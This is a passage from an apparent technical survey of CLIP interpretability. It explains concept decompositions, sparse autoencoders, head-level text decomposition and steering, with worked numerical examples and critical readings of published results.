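In that portrait test, rebuilding the embeddings from short lists lowered the scores only slightly from those of plain CLIP, which were 0.91 for glasses and 0.98 for gender. The drop is much larger when the classes are finer. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared SpLiCE with plain CLIP and with their own method, EZPC. They trained EZPC on 80% of the classes in each collection and took the harmonic mean of the accuracy on those classes and the accuracy on the rest.

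| Pictures | CLIP | SpLiCE | EZPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.693 | 0.389 | 0.682 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.530 | 0.300 | 0.481 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.352 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.070 | 0.465 |

These measurements come from a competitor and used SpLiCE's default settings on an older version of CLIP than Bhalla and colleagues used, so a better-tuned SpLiCE might lose less accuracy. The sharp drop in accuracy on birds still makes sense, because no short list of common words separates a red-breasted merganser from its relatives. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably.

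The same problem affects how they interpret the part of the embedding that SpLiCE fails to rebuild. Measured by cosine similarity, their word dictionary often reconstructs CLIP embeddings no better than 15,000 random vectors do, although it does much better at classification. They suggest that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. However, at least some of it is information for which SpLiCE's vocabulary has no word, since the differences between bird species are meaningful and CLIP's embeddings contain enough of them to score 0.474.

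### Dividing a classification score among concepts

EZPC starts from CLIP's decision instead of the embedding. It measures the image's embedding v and the class name's embedding t along a set of concept vectors $a_j$, and replaces their similarity with

$$\text{score}=\sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j)$$

Each term is one concept's contribution, and it is large only if the image and the class name both score highly on that concept. The concept vectors start as the text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers". GPT-3 wrote these phrases for the class names, producing 4,751 phrases for ImageNet. Training then adjusts the vectors while keeping them close to the original phrases and the class probabilities close to CLIP's. EZPC doesn't have to solve an optimization problem for each new image, so it takes 5.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.8 for CLIP alone and 339 for SpLiCE. The full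 sum is long because every concept contributes to every score, but the explanation shows users only the ten largest terms.

Ozdemir and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction because the contributions do add up to the score, but many different sets of contributions add up to the same score. Suppose the image is (0.8, 0.6) and the class name is (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.96. If the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each concept contributes 0.48. If they are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the first contributes 0.96 and the second nothing. The explanation changes, but the score and the decision stay the same. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept names are right, as with the random strings that Gare and colleagues used.

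The requirement that the vectors stay near their phrases does support the names, but it conflicts with the aim of agreeing with CLIP. Weighting agreement with CLIP 100 times as heavily improved the score on 100-class ImageNet from 0.682 to 0.692, but irrelevant concepts appeared among the top ten. Even at the normal setting, "a hammock" helps explain pictures of the sea that contain no hammock, probably because the word is associated with the class name, and "a pack of dholes" appears among the concepts for cardinals. Ozdemir and colleagues also compared the responses for one bird, the indigo bunting, with outlines of the animal. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of pictures, and the strongest response to "a red face" did so in 1.7%. This is good evidence for those two phrases, but many more would need the same test.

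### Learning the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its concept vectors from the embeddings, so it isn't limited to words that somebody thought of. It has two layers:

$$a=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(v-b)+c\bigr),\qquad \hat v=W_d\,a+b$$

The encoder layer $W_e$ turns the embedding into a much longer list of activations a, one for each unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder layer $W_d$ holds one vector per unit. It multiplies each vector by its unit's activation and adds the results to get the rebuilt embedding $\hat v$. The vectors b and c are trained offsets. If four units receive 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, ReLU changes the −0.3 to 0, and the decoder adds 0.9 times the first vector, 0.5 times the second and 0.1 times the fourth.

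Without a further rule, nearly all the units could be active for every image. One common remedy is to train with the loss

$$\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

which is SpLiCE's objective again, except that training now changes the dictionary as well. It has the same drawback of making every activation too small. The other remedy, called TopK, keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example above becomes 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. TopK doesn't shrink what it keeps, but it allows a blank wall as many concepts as a crowded market.

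Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided choosing a single k. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, rebuilds each embedding several times during training, first from the 64 largest activations, then from larger and larger sets up to all 6,144 units. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|v-\hat v_i\|^2$$

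The units kept at small k have to capture the broad content of a picture, and the others can add detail. In one version, the factors $\alpha_i$ weight the small sets more heavily.

They trained it on CLIP's summary vectors, which have 768 numbers in the version they used, and tested it on ImageNet. The SAE left 0.7% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, while an ordinary TopK SAE left 17.2% with 64 active units and 1.1% with 256. But it doesn't produce a short list, because on average 17% of its 6,144 units are active. That is about 1,050 units, more than the number of values in the original embedding. The training allows a user to keep only the largest few activations, but this increases the error.

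### How a learned concept gets its name

An SAE's units are identified only by number. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) introduced a way to label them that takes little computation. The method embeds a large vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder and gives each unit the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the unit's decoder vector. Because some word always has the highest similarity, every unit gets a label, even when no word in the vocabulary fits it well.

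Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accepted a name only if it passed three checks. The cosine similarity had to exceed 0.42, the best word had to score at least twice as high as the next, and each word could go to only one unit. This left names for 140 of the 6,144 units in their Matryoshka SAE, or about 2%. One of these units is named "smile", and the images and captions that activate it most strongly all show or mention smiling.

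The 2% probably depends as much on the checks as on the units. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfect unit for blue would have a close runner-up and fail the second check. The cut-off of 0.42 also depends on how the word embeddings are prepared. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's offset b from them, as is usual, even the best cosines were only 0.15 to 0.2. More than 95% of the words had the same best unit with or without the subtraction, so it affects the scores more than it affects which unit ranks first.

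Other methods use images to name units, which avoids comparing a word with a direction across the gap between text and image embeddings. CLIP-Dissect, as *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, records a unit's activation on many images and CLIP's score for each word on the same images, then picks the word whose scores best match the pattern of activations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) gives the images with the highest activations to a language model that accepts images and asks it to summarize what they share. This can produce a phrase instead of a single word, but, as with any label based on examples, the images may share more than one property. If the top images for a unit all show leather sofas in dark rooms, it's impossible to tell from the images alone whether the unit detects leather, sofas or dark rooms.

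### Changing a unit and drawing the result

One can test a unit's name by increasing the unit and checking whether a model that uses the embedding responds as the name implies, for example as if the face were more bearded when the "bearded" unit is raised. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with a gender classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction for a woman's portrait towards "male", and raising "blonde" moved the prediction for a man's towards "female". They also raised a "germany" unit from 0.3 to 20 and then 30 in the embedding of an Irish police car, and a German police car became its closest neighbour apart from the original picture. Activations above 15 occurred only 21 times over the ImageNet validation set, so the edited embedding was unlike almost anything the SAE normally produces.

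Researchers can also make edits inside the image encoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected units made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, in which a written word in the picture misleads the model. It also reports that such edits worked best in the middle layers.

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) uses image generation to show more directly what a unit does. Daujotas trained an SAE with 163,840 units on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. He then changed a unit in an image's embedding and generated a picture from the result with Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can take a CLIP image embedding in place of a prompt.

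The SAE explained 88% of the variance, and pictures drawn from the rebuilt embeddings alone looked worse than the originals. Daujotas fixed this by adding back the error $v-\hat v$ after each edit. If the edit changes unit j from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, the embedding that reaches Kandinsky is

$$v'=\hat v+(a_j'-a_j)\,d_j+(v-\hat v)=v+(a_j'-a_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the unit's decoder vector. The reconstruction cancels out. The experiment therefore tests whether moving a real embedding along $d_j$ has the expected effect, and it would work in the same way for a direction from a probe or any other source.

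To compare units, Daujotas applied each one to the same neutral picture at 7.5 times its highest activation in the data. A human rater looked at 200 of the resulting images, chosen at random, and judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change, such as turning the subject into an American robin or showing three of something. Units for printed text or compression artefacts tended to leave the picture unchanged. Gemini, Google's language model, proposed a label for each unit from the edited image and the images that activated the unit most. The rater judged 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels good or great, so a unit can have a clear visible effect and still be hard to describe in words.

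These figures are encouraging, but the test was small. About 105,000 of the 163,840 units never activated, and the edits were again far larger than anything in ordinary embeddings. Kandinsky also has its own biases, so its images show how that generator responds to the direction, and the direction might affect CLIP's own comparisons differently.

In a follow-up post, *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP* (2024), Daujotas trained a smaller SAE, with 81,920 units, on 5 million more varied pictures. It explained 65% of the variance with about 60 active units per image. Many of those units represented nearly the same thing, such as several kinds of cat, so he grouped them by clustering the decoder vectors of an image's active units by direction. He tried different numbers of clusters and kept the largest number for which every cluster had a reasonable share of the total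 activation. Users can then turn a whole group up or down. One reader noticed that the "tiger" in the demonstration was really a leopard, because the drawings came out spotted or black and never striped.

### Local details and whole-image information

A unit's name also doesn't specify how much of the image the unit responds to. A "dog" unit might respond to the whole animal or to a patch of fur. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) distinguished these cases using SAEs trained on CLIP's patch vectors, where each unit has an activation at every position in the image.

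Ro and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from the same image, one shifted by a single patch. The overlap has identical pixels in both, so a unit that detects fur should activate on the same fur, but the activation of a unit that depends on the wider scene may move because the surroundings have changed slightly. They measured how far the activation has to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, divided it by the diagonal of the overlap and averaged over the five images that activate the unit most. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, they set the threshold at 0.14, which on its 13-by-13 overlap means an average move of about 2.6 patches. This classified 17,329 units as local and 7,247 as image-wide.

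The image-wide units respond mostly to a few patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier research found that such patches often sit in plain background and hold information about the whole image. To see what each group of units contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted that group's part from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on the remainder.

| CLIP version and vectors | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
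|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unchanged | 74.82% | 25.87 |
| ViT-B/16, image-wide units removed | 75.54% | 26.02 |
| ViT-B/16, local units removed | 64.86% | 11.65 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, unchanged | 80.69% | 24.89 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, image-wide units removed | 82.11% | 24.00 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, local units removed | 82.89% | 15.48 |

Segmentation, which labels every pixel, clearly depends on the local units in both models, though in ViT-B/16 that group is also 2.4 times as large, which may explain part of the drop in performance when it is removed. The classification results are harder to interpret. In the larger model, removing either group improves classification, so the two must partly duplicate each other, and a linear probe seems to do better with only one of them.

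### Different seeds, different dictionaries

All of this assumes that an SAE discovers concepts already in the embeddings. But two SAEs can learn quite different dictionaries even if they differ only in their seed, the value that determines the random numbers training starts from. If a "melancholy" unit appears in one run and not in the next, it is hard to say that CLIP has a concept of melancholy.

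Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained each SAE three times to measure how closely the learned dictionaries agree. For any two runs, they matched the units one to one so that the decoder vectors were as similar as possible overall, then averaged the cosine similarity of the matched units. They also correlated the activations of matched units on the same inputs, since two units can have similar vectors and still respond to different images.

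They attribute the problem to the encoder layer, which has to compute all the activations in one step. Training then uses these rough values to adjust the dictionary. In artificial data built from 3,072 known vectors, an SAE recovered the dictionary almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.983, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary and solving for the best activations separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 vectors, a TopK SAE recovered almost nothing (0.181), and improving the activations after training made no difference, so the fix has to be applied during training.

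Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. For each input it solves

$$\tfrac12\|v-W_d\,a-b\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j,\qquad a_j\ge 0$$

which is half of SpLiCE's objective with a learned dictionary and an offset. It then keeps the concepts that came out above zero and fits their weights again without the penalty. In the sofa example, this turns (0.6, 0.4, 0) back into (0.8, 0.6, 0). Only then does it update the dictionary, with an extra penalty if two concepts active for the same input have very similar vectors.

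ConSDL was tested on 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, half with vision models and half with language models. Its dictionaries agreed with an average cosine of 0.84, and its activations with an average correlation of 0.78. The reported gains imply averages of about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six kinds of SAE it was compared with. The gains over the best competing method on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% and 13.3%.

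In the largest dictionary for CLIP, about 9,000 of 12,288 concepts reappeared in other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for a standard SAE. The remaining concepts, more than a quarter of the dictionary, depended on the random seed.

Agreement alone can be misleading. Solving for the activations without the two extra steps gave CLIP dictionaries that matched better between runs (0.84, against 0.78 for the full method), but 9,270 of their 12,288 vectors were near-copies of others, compared with one for the full method. Two runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed had usually found the true dictionary (the correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for activations), but CLIP has no known true dictionary to check against.

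Even when a dictionary is stable, the person who sets its size decides how finely it divides concepts. A single "golden retriever" concept in ConSDL's smallest CLIP dictionary corresponds to six in its largest, for things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies, and both descriptions are repeatable. ConSDL also takes longer to train than an SAE because it has to solve a small optimization problem for every input.

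### Concept cones

One could instead check a learned dictionary against concepts that people have labelled. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn a direction for each labelled concept. Both describe an activation vector as a sum of concept directions with weights that can't be negative. All the vectors that such sums can reach form a cone:

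$$\{\,w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots \;:\; w_j\ge 0\,\}$$

For example, the cone for the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the wedge between them. It contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), which would require a coefficient of −1 on the first direction. SpLiCE also uses a cone, with word vectors as its directions, so a fixed vocabulary and a learned dictionary are two ways of choosing a cone.

If an SAE has found the concepts that people care about, its cone should contain the labelled directions, and a few units should be enough to build each one. Rocchi and colleagues tested this by measuring coverage, the share of labelled directions that an SAE can rebuild. They compared trained SAEs with random, untrained ones on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2.

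The random SAEs had much higher coverage than the trained ones. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, the random SAE covered 91% and the trained one 1.3%. Random vectors point in all directions, so positive sums of them can reach almost any vector, while a trained dictionary concentrates on the directions found in real images. The trained SAE did better on other measures. Its activations predicted 76% of the variance in the labelled concepts' scores, against 20% for the random one, and its units matched individual concepts more closely (0.34 against 0.13).

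Rocchi and colleagues conclude that researchers have to read the measures together, and that labelled concepts are only a partial reference because people's biases affect which concepts they choose and how they label them. The results also depend on the choice of pictures. On photographs of birds, the same transformer's trained and random SAEs matched individual concepts about equally well, at 0.0922 and 0.0919, and the random SAE still predicted 71% of the variance in the concept scores, compared with 81% for the trained SAE.

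## Which parts of CLIP's image encoder contribute which attributes?

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders split a finished embedding into concepts, regardless of how the encoder produced it. One can also split the embedding into the contributions from each part of the encoder. This is unusually easy in CLIP's transformer encoders because they build the embedding by adding vectors together.

### Why the embedding is a sum

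The class token in a vision transformer is an extra vector that becomes the summary of the image. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Each step adds an update to the existing vectors, so the class token's final vector is its starting vector plus all the updates. An attention update is itself a sum over several parallel heads, each of which adds up weighted contributions from the patches.

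Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to write the embedding v as

$$v=Ps+\sum_l\sum_h\sum_i c_{i,l,h}+\sum_l P\,m_l,\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here, s is the class token's starting vector, $m_l$ is the update from the MLP in layer l, and P is the final matrix that maps into the space shared with text. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of head h in layer l from position i. It depends on the vector $z_i^{l-1}$ that enters the layer at that position, the head's fixed matrix $W^{l,h}$, and the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, which changes with the image.

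Every contribution is a vector in the shared space, so we can compare it with a caption. Suppose three heads contribute (0.5, 0.1), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3), and the caption "leather" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with "leather" are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.30. These add up to 1.12, which is also the dot product of "leather" with the sum of the three vectors, (0.8, 0.8).

EZPC's contributions also add up to the score, but they change with the choice of concept vectors. In Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition, the architecture determines the parts, and only the labels given to them are open to dispute. Just before applying P, the encoder rescales the class token's vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues measure this amount for each image and then treat it as a constant. The contributions therefore add up exactly for the original image,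 but subtracting one head's contribution only approximates the output of an encoder without that head.

### The last four attention layers

To find out which parts of the encoder matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a part's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images. The part then adds the same vector to every embedding, so it can't help distinguish images. Doing this to all the MLPs in ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%, and two other sizes of CLIP lost 3.2 and 1.7 points. Averaging out all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when those four were averaged out too. In ViT-L/14, the last four layers contain 64 attention heads, few enough for a person to examine individually.

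### Labelling a head with text

The labelling algorithm, TextSpan, handles one head at a time.

1. Run the encoder on many images and store the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498, which they had ChatGPT write.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every stored contribution, and pick the description whose scores vary most from image to image.
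4. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then go back to step 3.

Variation matters more than a high score because a head that adds the same amount of "outdoors" to every picture doesn't help tell the pictures apart. Removing the direction of each chosen description from the rest of the pool keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head contributes (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) to four images, and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). Their scores have variances of 9, 6.12 and 1, so "red" comes first. Removing its direction shortens "orange" to (0, 0.6) and reduces the variance of its scores to 0.36. "Striped" still has a variance of 1, so it comes second.

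In ViT-L/14 some heads turned out to have an obvious theme.

| Head | Some of its top descriptions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop | colour |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | location |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3 | counting |
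| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F and D | letters |
| Layer 21, head 4 | dogs, a bridge, the letter R | none obvious |

Searching for similar pictures using a single head's contribution, instead of the whole embedding, finds pictures that match that head's theme. For one example image, the colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects and the counting head returned pictures with two objects.

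Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced each of the 64 contributions with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because each head in this model can only produce vectors within a 64-dimensional subspace. TextSpan first projects the descriptions into that subspace, so almost any 60 different descriptions would preserve most of the contribution. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions did better than common words or random vectors at every list length tested, from 10 upwards.

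Adding up the same terms by position instead of by head shows which patches raised the similarity to a caption. When used to separate objects from their background, the resulting heat maps labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A heat map can also show how much each patch contributed to a single description through a single head. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to one location head's "Paris" direction. By the last layers, though, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so the map shows where the information was when the head used it, which may not be where it was in the original image.

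### Removing the location heads

If a head contributes information about location, removing it should make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. CLIP often mistakes a land bird over water for a water bird. The researchers used the TextSpan labels to select the location heads by hand, then replaced each head's contribution with its average. The table gives the accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst result.

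| CLIP version | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Ten random heads removed (best of five tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The ViT-L/14 result is good evidence that the labels are right, especially since accuracy on water birds over water barely changed (93.1% to 92.1%). The results for the other two models are weaker evidence. In ViT-B/16, the best random removal produced more than half of the gain, and in ViT-H/14, the largest model, removing the location heads also lowered accuracy on water birds over water by 7.5 points.

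### Encoders that have no text encoder

DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its heads' contributions can't be compared with text directly. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, addressed this in two steps. First, their program works backwards through the network's computations and splits the embedding wherever the operations are linear, so they don't need a new derivation for each architecture. They then train one linear map per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions could make a texture component look like a shape component.

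They checked the maps on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, because its own class vectors provide labels without CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten labels for a component matched those found through CLIP. With a single map shared by all the components, the figure was 8%. The text labels for these encoders are therefore much less reliable than those for CLIP itself.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also gave up on assigning one role to each component, and instead scored every pairing of component and attribute. For "pattern", they embed phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", then measure how closely a component's contribution follows the full image embedding within the directions those phrases span. Replacing the contributions of the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds with their averages raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds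 in all six encoders. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO and from 50.7% to 74.4% for their CLIP model. DINOv2, already at 96.7%, rose to 97.8%.

The concentration in the last few layers also varies between encoders. CLIP and DINOv2 lost their accuracy quickly as the last layers' contributions were removed, but the encoders trained on ImageNet declined slowly and reached zero only after the contributions of more than half of the layers were removed.

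### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet CLIP

OpenAI also released versions of CLIP built on ResNet, an older design that applies ReLU after every addition. ReLU's output can't be divided among its inputs, so the embedding can't be split into a sum across all the layers. But these encoders end with a single attention layer that has no ReLU after it. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits the embedding there into contributions from pairs of one neuron (a channel of the last convolutional layer) and one attention head that the neuron's output passes through.

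Replacing each pair's contribution with a multiple of one fixed direction, plus a constant, left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. The first result follows from the formula, in which a pair contributes a fixed row of the head's matrix multiplied by a number that depends on the image. It is still useful, because a single direction is much easier to label. A separate, empirical finding is that a fixed 20% of the pairs carries most of the information, since averaging out the other 80% lowers accuracy by only about 5%.

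A neuron-head pair can be more specific than the neuron alone. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. Bu and Gandelsman found that pairs still mix unrelated concepts. They counted far more pairs than neurons whose top images closely resemble one another, but there are also many more pairs in total, because every neuron forms a pair with each head.

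### Reading concepts from the weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images one feeds in. A head that distinguishes kinds of snow would seem useless on a collection of beach photographs. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) avoid images altogether and analyse the head's fixed matrix W with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites its effect on an incoming vector z as

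$$Wz=\sum_j \sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a direction the head detects in its input, $v_j$ is the direction it adds in response, and $\sigma_j$ scales how much it adds. If $\sigma_j$ is 2 and the incoming vector has a component of 0.5 along $u_j$, the head adds $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ times $v_j$, before weighting by attention. A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs of directions, so the method, SITH, can find several concepts in one head.

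SITH names an output direction by approximating it with a few word embeddings, much as SpLiCE does for an image. It picks the words one at a time, scoring each candidate on how well it matches the part of the direction that is still unexplained, with a bonus for resembling the words already chosen. Without the bonus, the lists reconstruct the direction more accurately but are less coherent. Because the bonus favors related words, a coherent list is poor evidence that the direction itself is coherent.

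SITH's agreement with TextSpan is better evidence, and the two methods can be compared directly because both teams studied the same version of ViT-L/14. For head 7 of layer 22, TextSpan's descriptions are about the four seasons, and SITH's strongest direction gives "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". In the location head of layer 21, one SITH direction gives "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "sandiego". Gentile and colleagues chose which examples to print, and both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, but they don't share images or an algorithm.

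On Waterbirds, a language model picked out the directions related to backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set their strengths to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of random directions gave 45.1%. Removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0% in their rerun, so removing individual directions worked slightly better. Other edits had less effect. Suppressing directions linked to nudity and violence was meant to steer searches towards safe content, but it raised the success rate for unsafe text queries only from 29.3% to 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained for this purpose.

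Analyzing the weights without images is a limitation as well as an advantage, because the weights show only what a head could add. How often the head adds it depends on the images and on where the head attends.

### Drawing one head's contribution

The Diffusion Steering Lens, from *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), shows a component's contribution as a picture instead of a list of words, which can only name things in the vocabulary. It uses Kandinsky 2.2, as Daujotas did, and Kandinsky's own CLIP encoder, which has 48 layers of 16 heads each.

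The method runs the encoder once on a photograph and once on random noise. It then takes the chosen head's output x from the photograph and x* from the noise, and exaggerates the difference:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x^*+100\,(x-x^*)$$

If an entry in the chosen head's output is 0.2 for the noise and 0.5 for the photograph, it becomes 30.2. This exaggerated output goes into the noise run, where every later head and MLP is fixed to the output it gave for plain noise, so the chosen head can affect the embedding only directly. Kandinsky then generates an image from the resulting embedding in 25 denoising steps. An earlier method, Diffusion Lens, feeds an intermediate vector straight to the generator. This worked for the running total, whose images began to resemble the photograph at around layer 30, but single heads mostly produced similar images unrelated to the input.

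Takatsuki and colleagues checked the drawings by removing heads. If a head's drawing resembles the photograph, removing that head should change the embedding more than removing others. This was generally true, and the relation was clearer than with Diffusion Lens, but removing some heads whose drawings closely resembled the photograph changed the embedding little.

For the second check, they pasted an object, such as a flower, over ordinary photographs. They then used LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, to classify whether the main subject of each head's drawing was a flower. Removing the heads whose drawings were classified as flowers moved the embedding back towards that of the original photograph. This worked almost as well as choosing heads by their measured effect on that goal, and better than removing the same number of heads whose drawings were not classified as flowers.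 This is a strong test because only the drawings determined which heads to remove.

The experiments used only eight ImageNet photographs, and multiplying the vector by 100 takes it far outside its normal range. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggeration may change the content and that the generator can add artefacts. A flower in a generated image is a good reason to test the head, but the details of the petals may well come from the generator, Kandinsky.

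### Effects that pass through later layers

The most serious objection to this analysis is that it follows only direct contributions. An MLP in the middle of the network may add almost nothing useful to the final sum and still determine the input that the last heads receive.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) showed that the 2023 measure, by which MLPs looked nearly irrelevant, can miss large effects. They followed each MLP neuron's output through all the later attention heads to the embedding in a 12-layer version of CLIP. Replacing these second-order contributions with their averages for the neurons of layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%.

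Disabling the neurons and rerunning the network should capture every indirect route at once, but it can understate their role. When the researchers replaced the same neurons' activations with averages, accuracy was 52.3%, so the damage looked much smaller. They attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers make up for the missing information. The direct sum can miss a neuron's role completely, and the second-order measure overlooks neurons that change where later heads attend, because it holds the attention weights fixed.

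Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, encountered a similar problem outside CLIP. They found a head that attended to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays in 62% of 200 images. Painting over the text moved the head's attention towards the lungs. Yet disabling the head in a diagnostic classifier changed 4.9% of the predictions for those images and 5.2% for the others, and disabling three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other components carry the same information. That is possible, but the classifier may also have made little use of the text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because they measured how painting over the text affected attention, not how it affected the diagnosis.

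### Heads with no single role

Many heads, like head 4 of layer 21, have descriptions with no obvious common theme. The descriptions for that head include dogs, a bridge and the letter R. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack one that fits it, or that several heads may have a clear role only when considered together.

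In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured how often heads have a coherent theme and whether those heads matter. ChatGPT proposed a concept for each head from its top five descriptions, and three language models judged how many of the five fitted. Disabling the heads with a perfect score cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 from 68.2% to 51.7%, while disabling those with a score of 0 or 1 cut it only to 65.4%. Disabling the same number of random heads also reduced accuracy less than disabling the perfect-scoring ones. In ViT-L/14 the difference was small, probably because larger models have more redundancy. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.7% without the perfect-scoring heads and to 77.6% without the low-scoring ones. Low-scoring heads can still matter. In a ViT-B/16 trained on different data, disabling them reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than disabling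 the high-scoring heads did.

One practical approach is to leave the unclear heads unnamed. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked only for heads that respond to written words, which typographic attacks exploit. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head and scored each unit by how varied the images that activate it are. Images that activate a writing detector have little in common apart from the text, whereas those that activate an object detector look alike. A second score measures how much a unit's activation depends on the patches that contain text. They selected only the heads at the extreme of these scores and moved those heads' attention away from the image patches.

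Suppressing certain heads in CLIP's image encoder improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP, and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 1%. A refined version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text, which brings the loss on ordinary pictures close to zero.

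## How can one find the images that two encoders group differently?

Subtracting DINOv2's embedding of a photograph from CLIP's would be meaningless because the two can have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers match, entries in the same position are unrelated. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem when comparing two image classifiers. It cuts out the pieces of each picture that most influenced the classifiers and groups all the pieces using a third network's embeddings. The comparison therefore depends on what the third network can tell apart.

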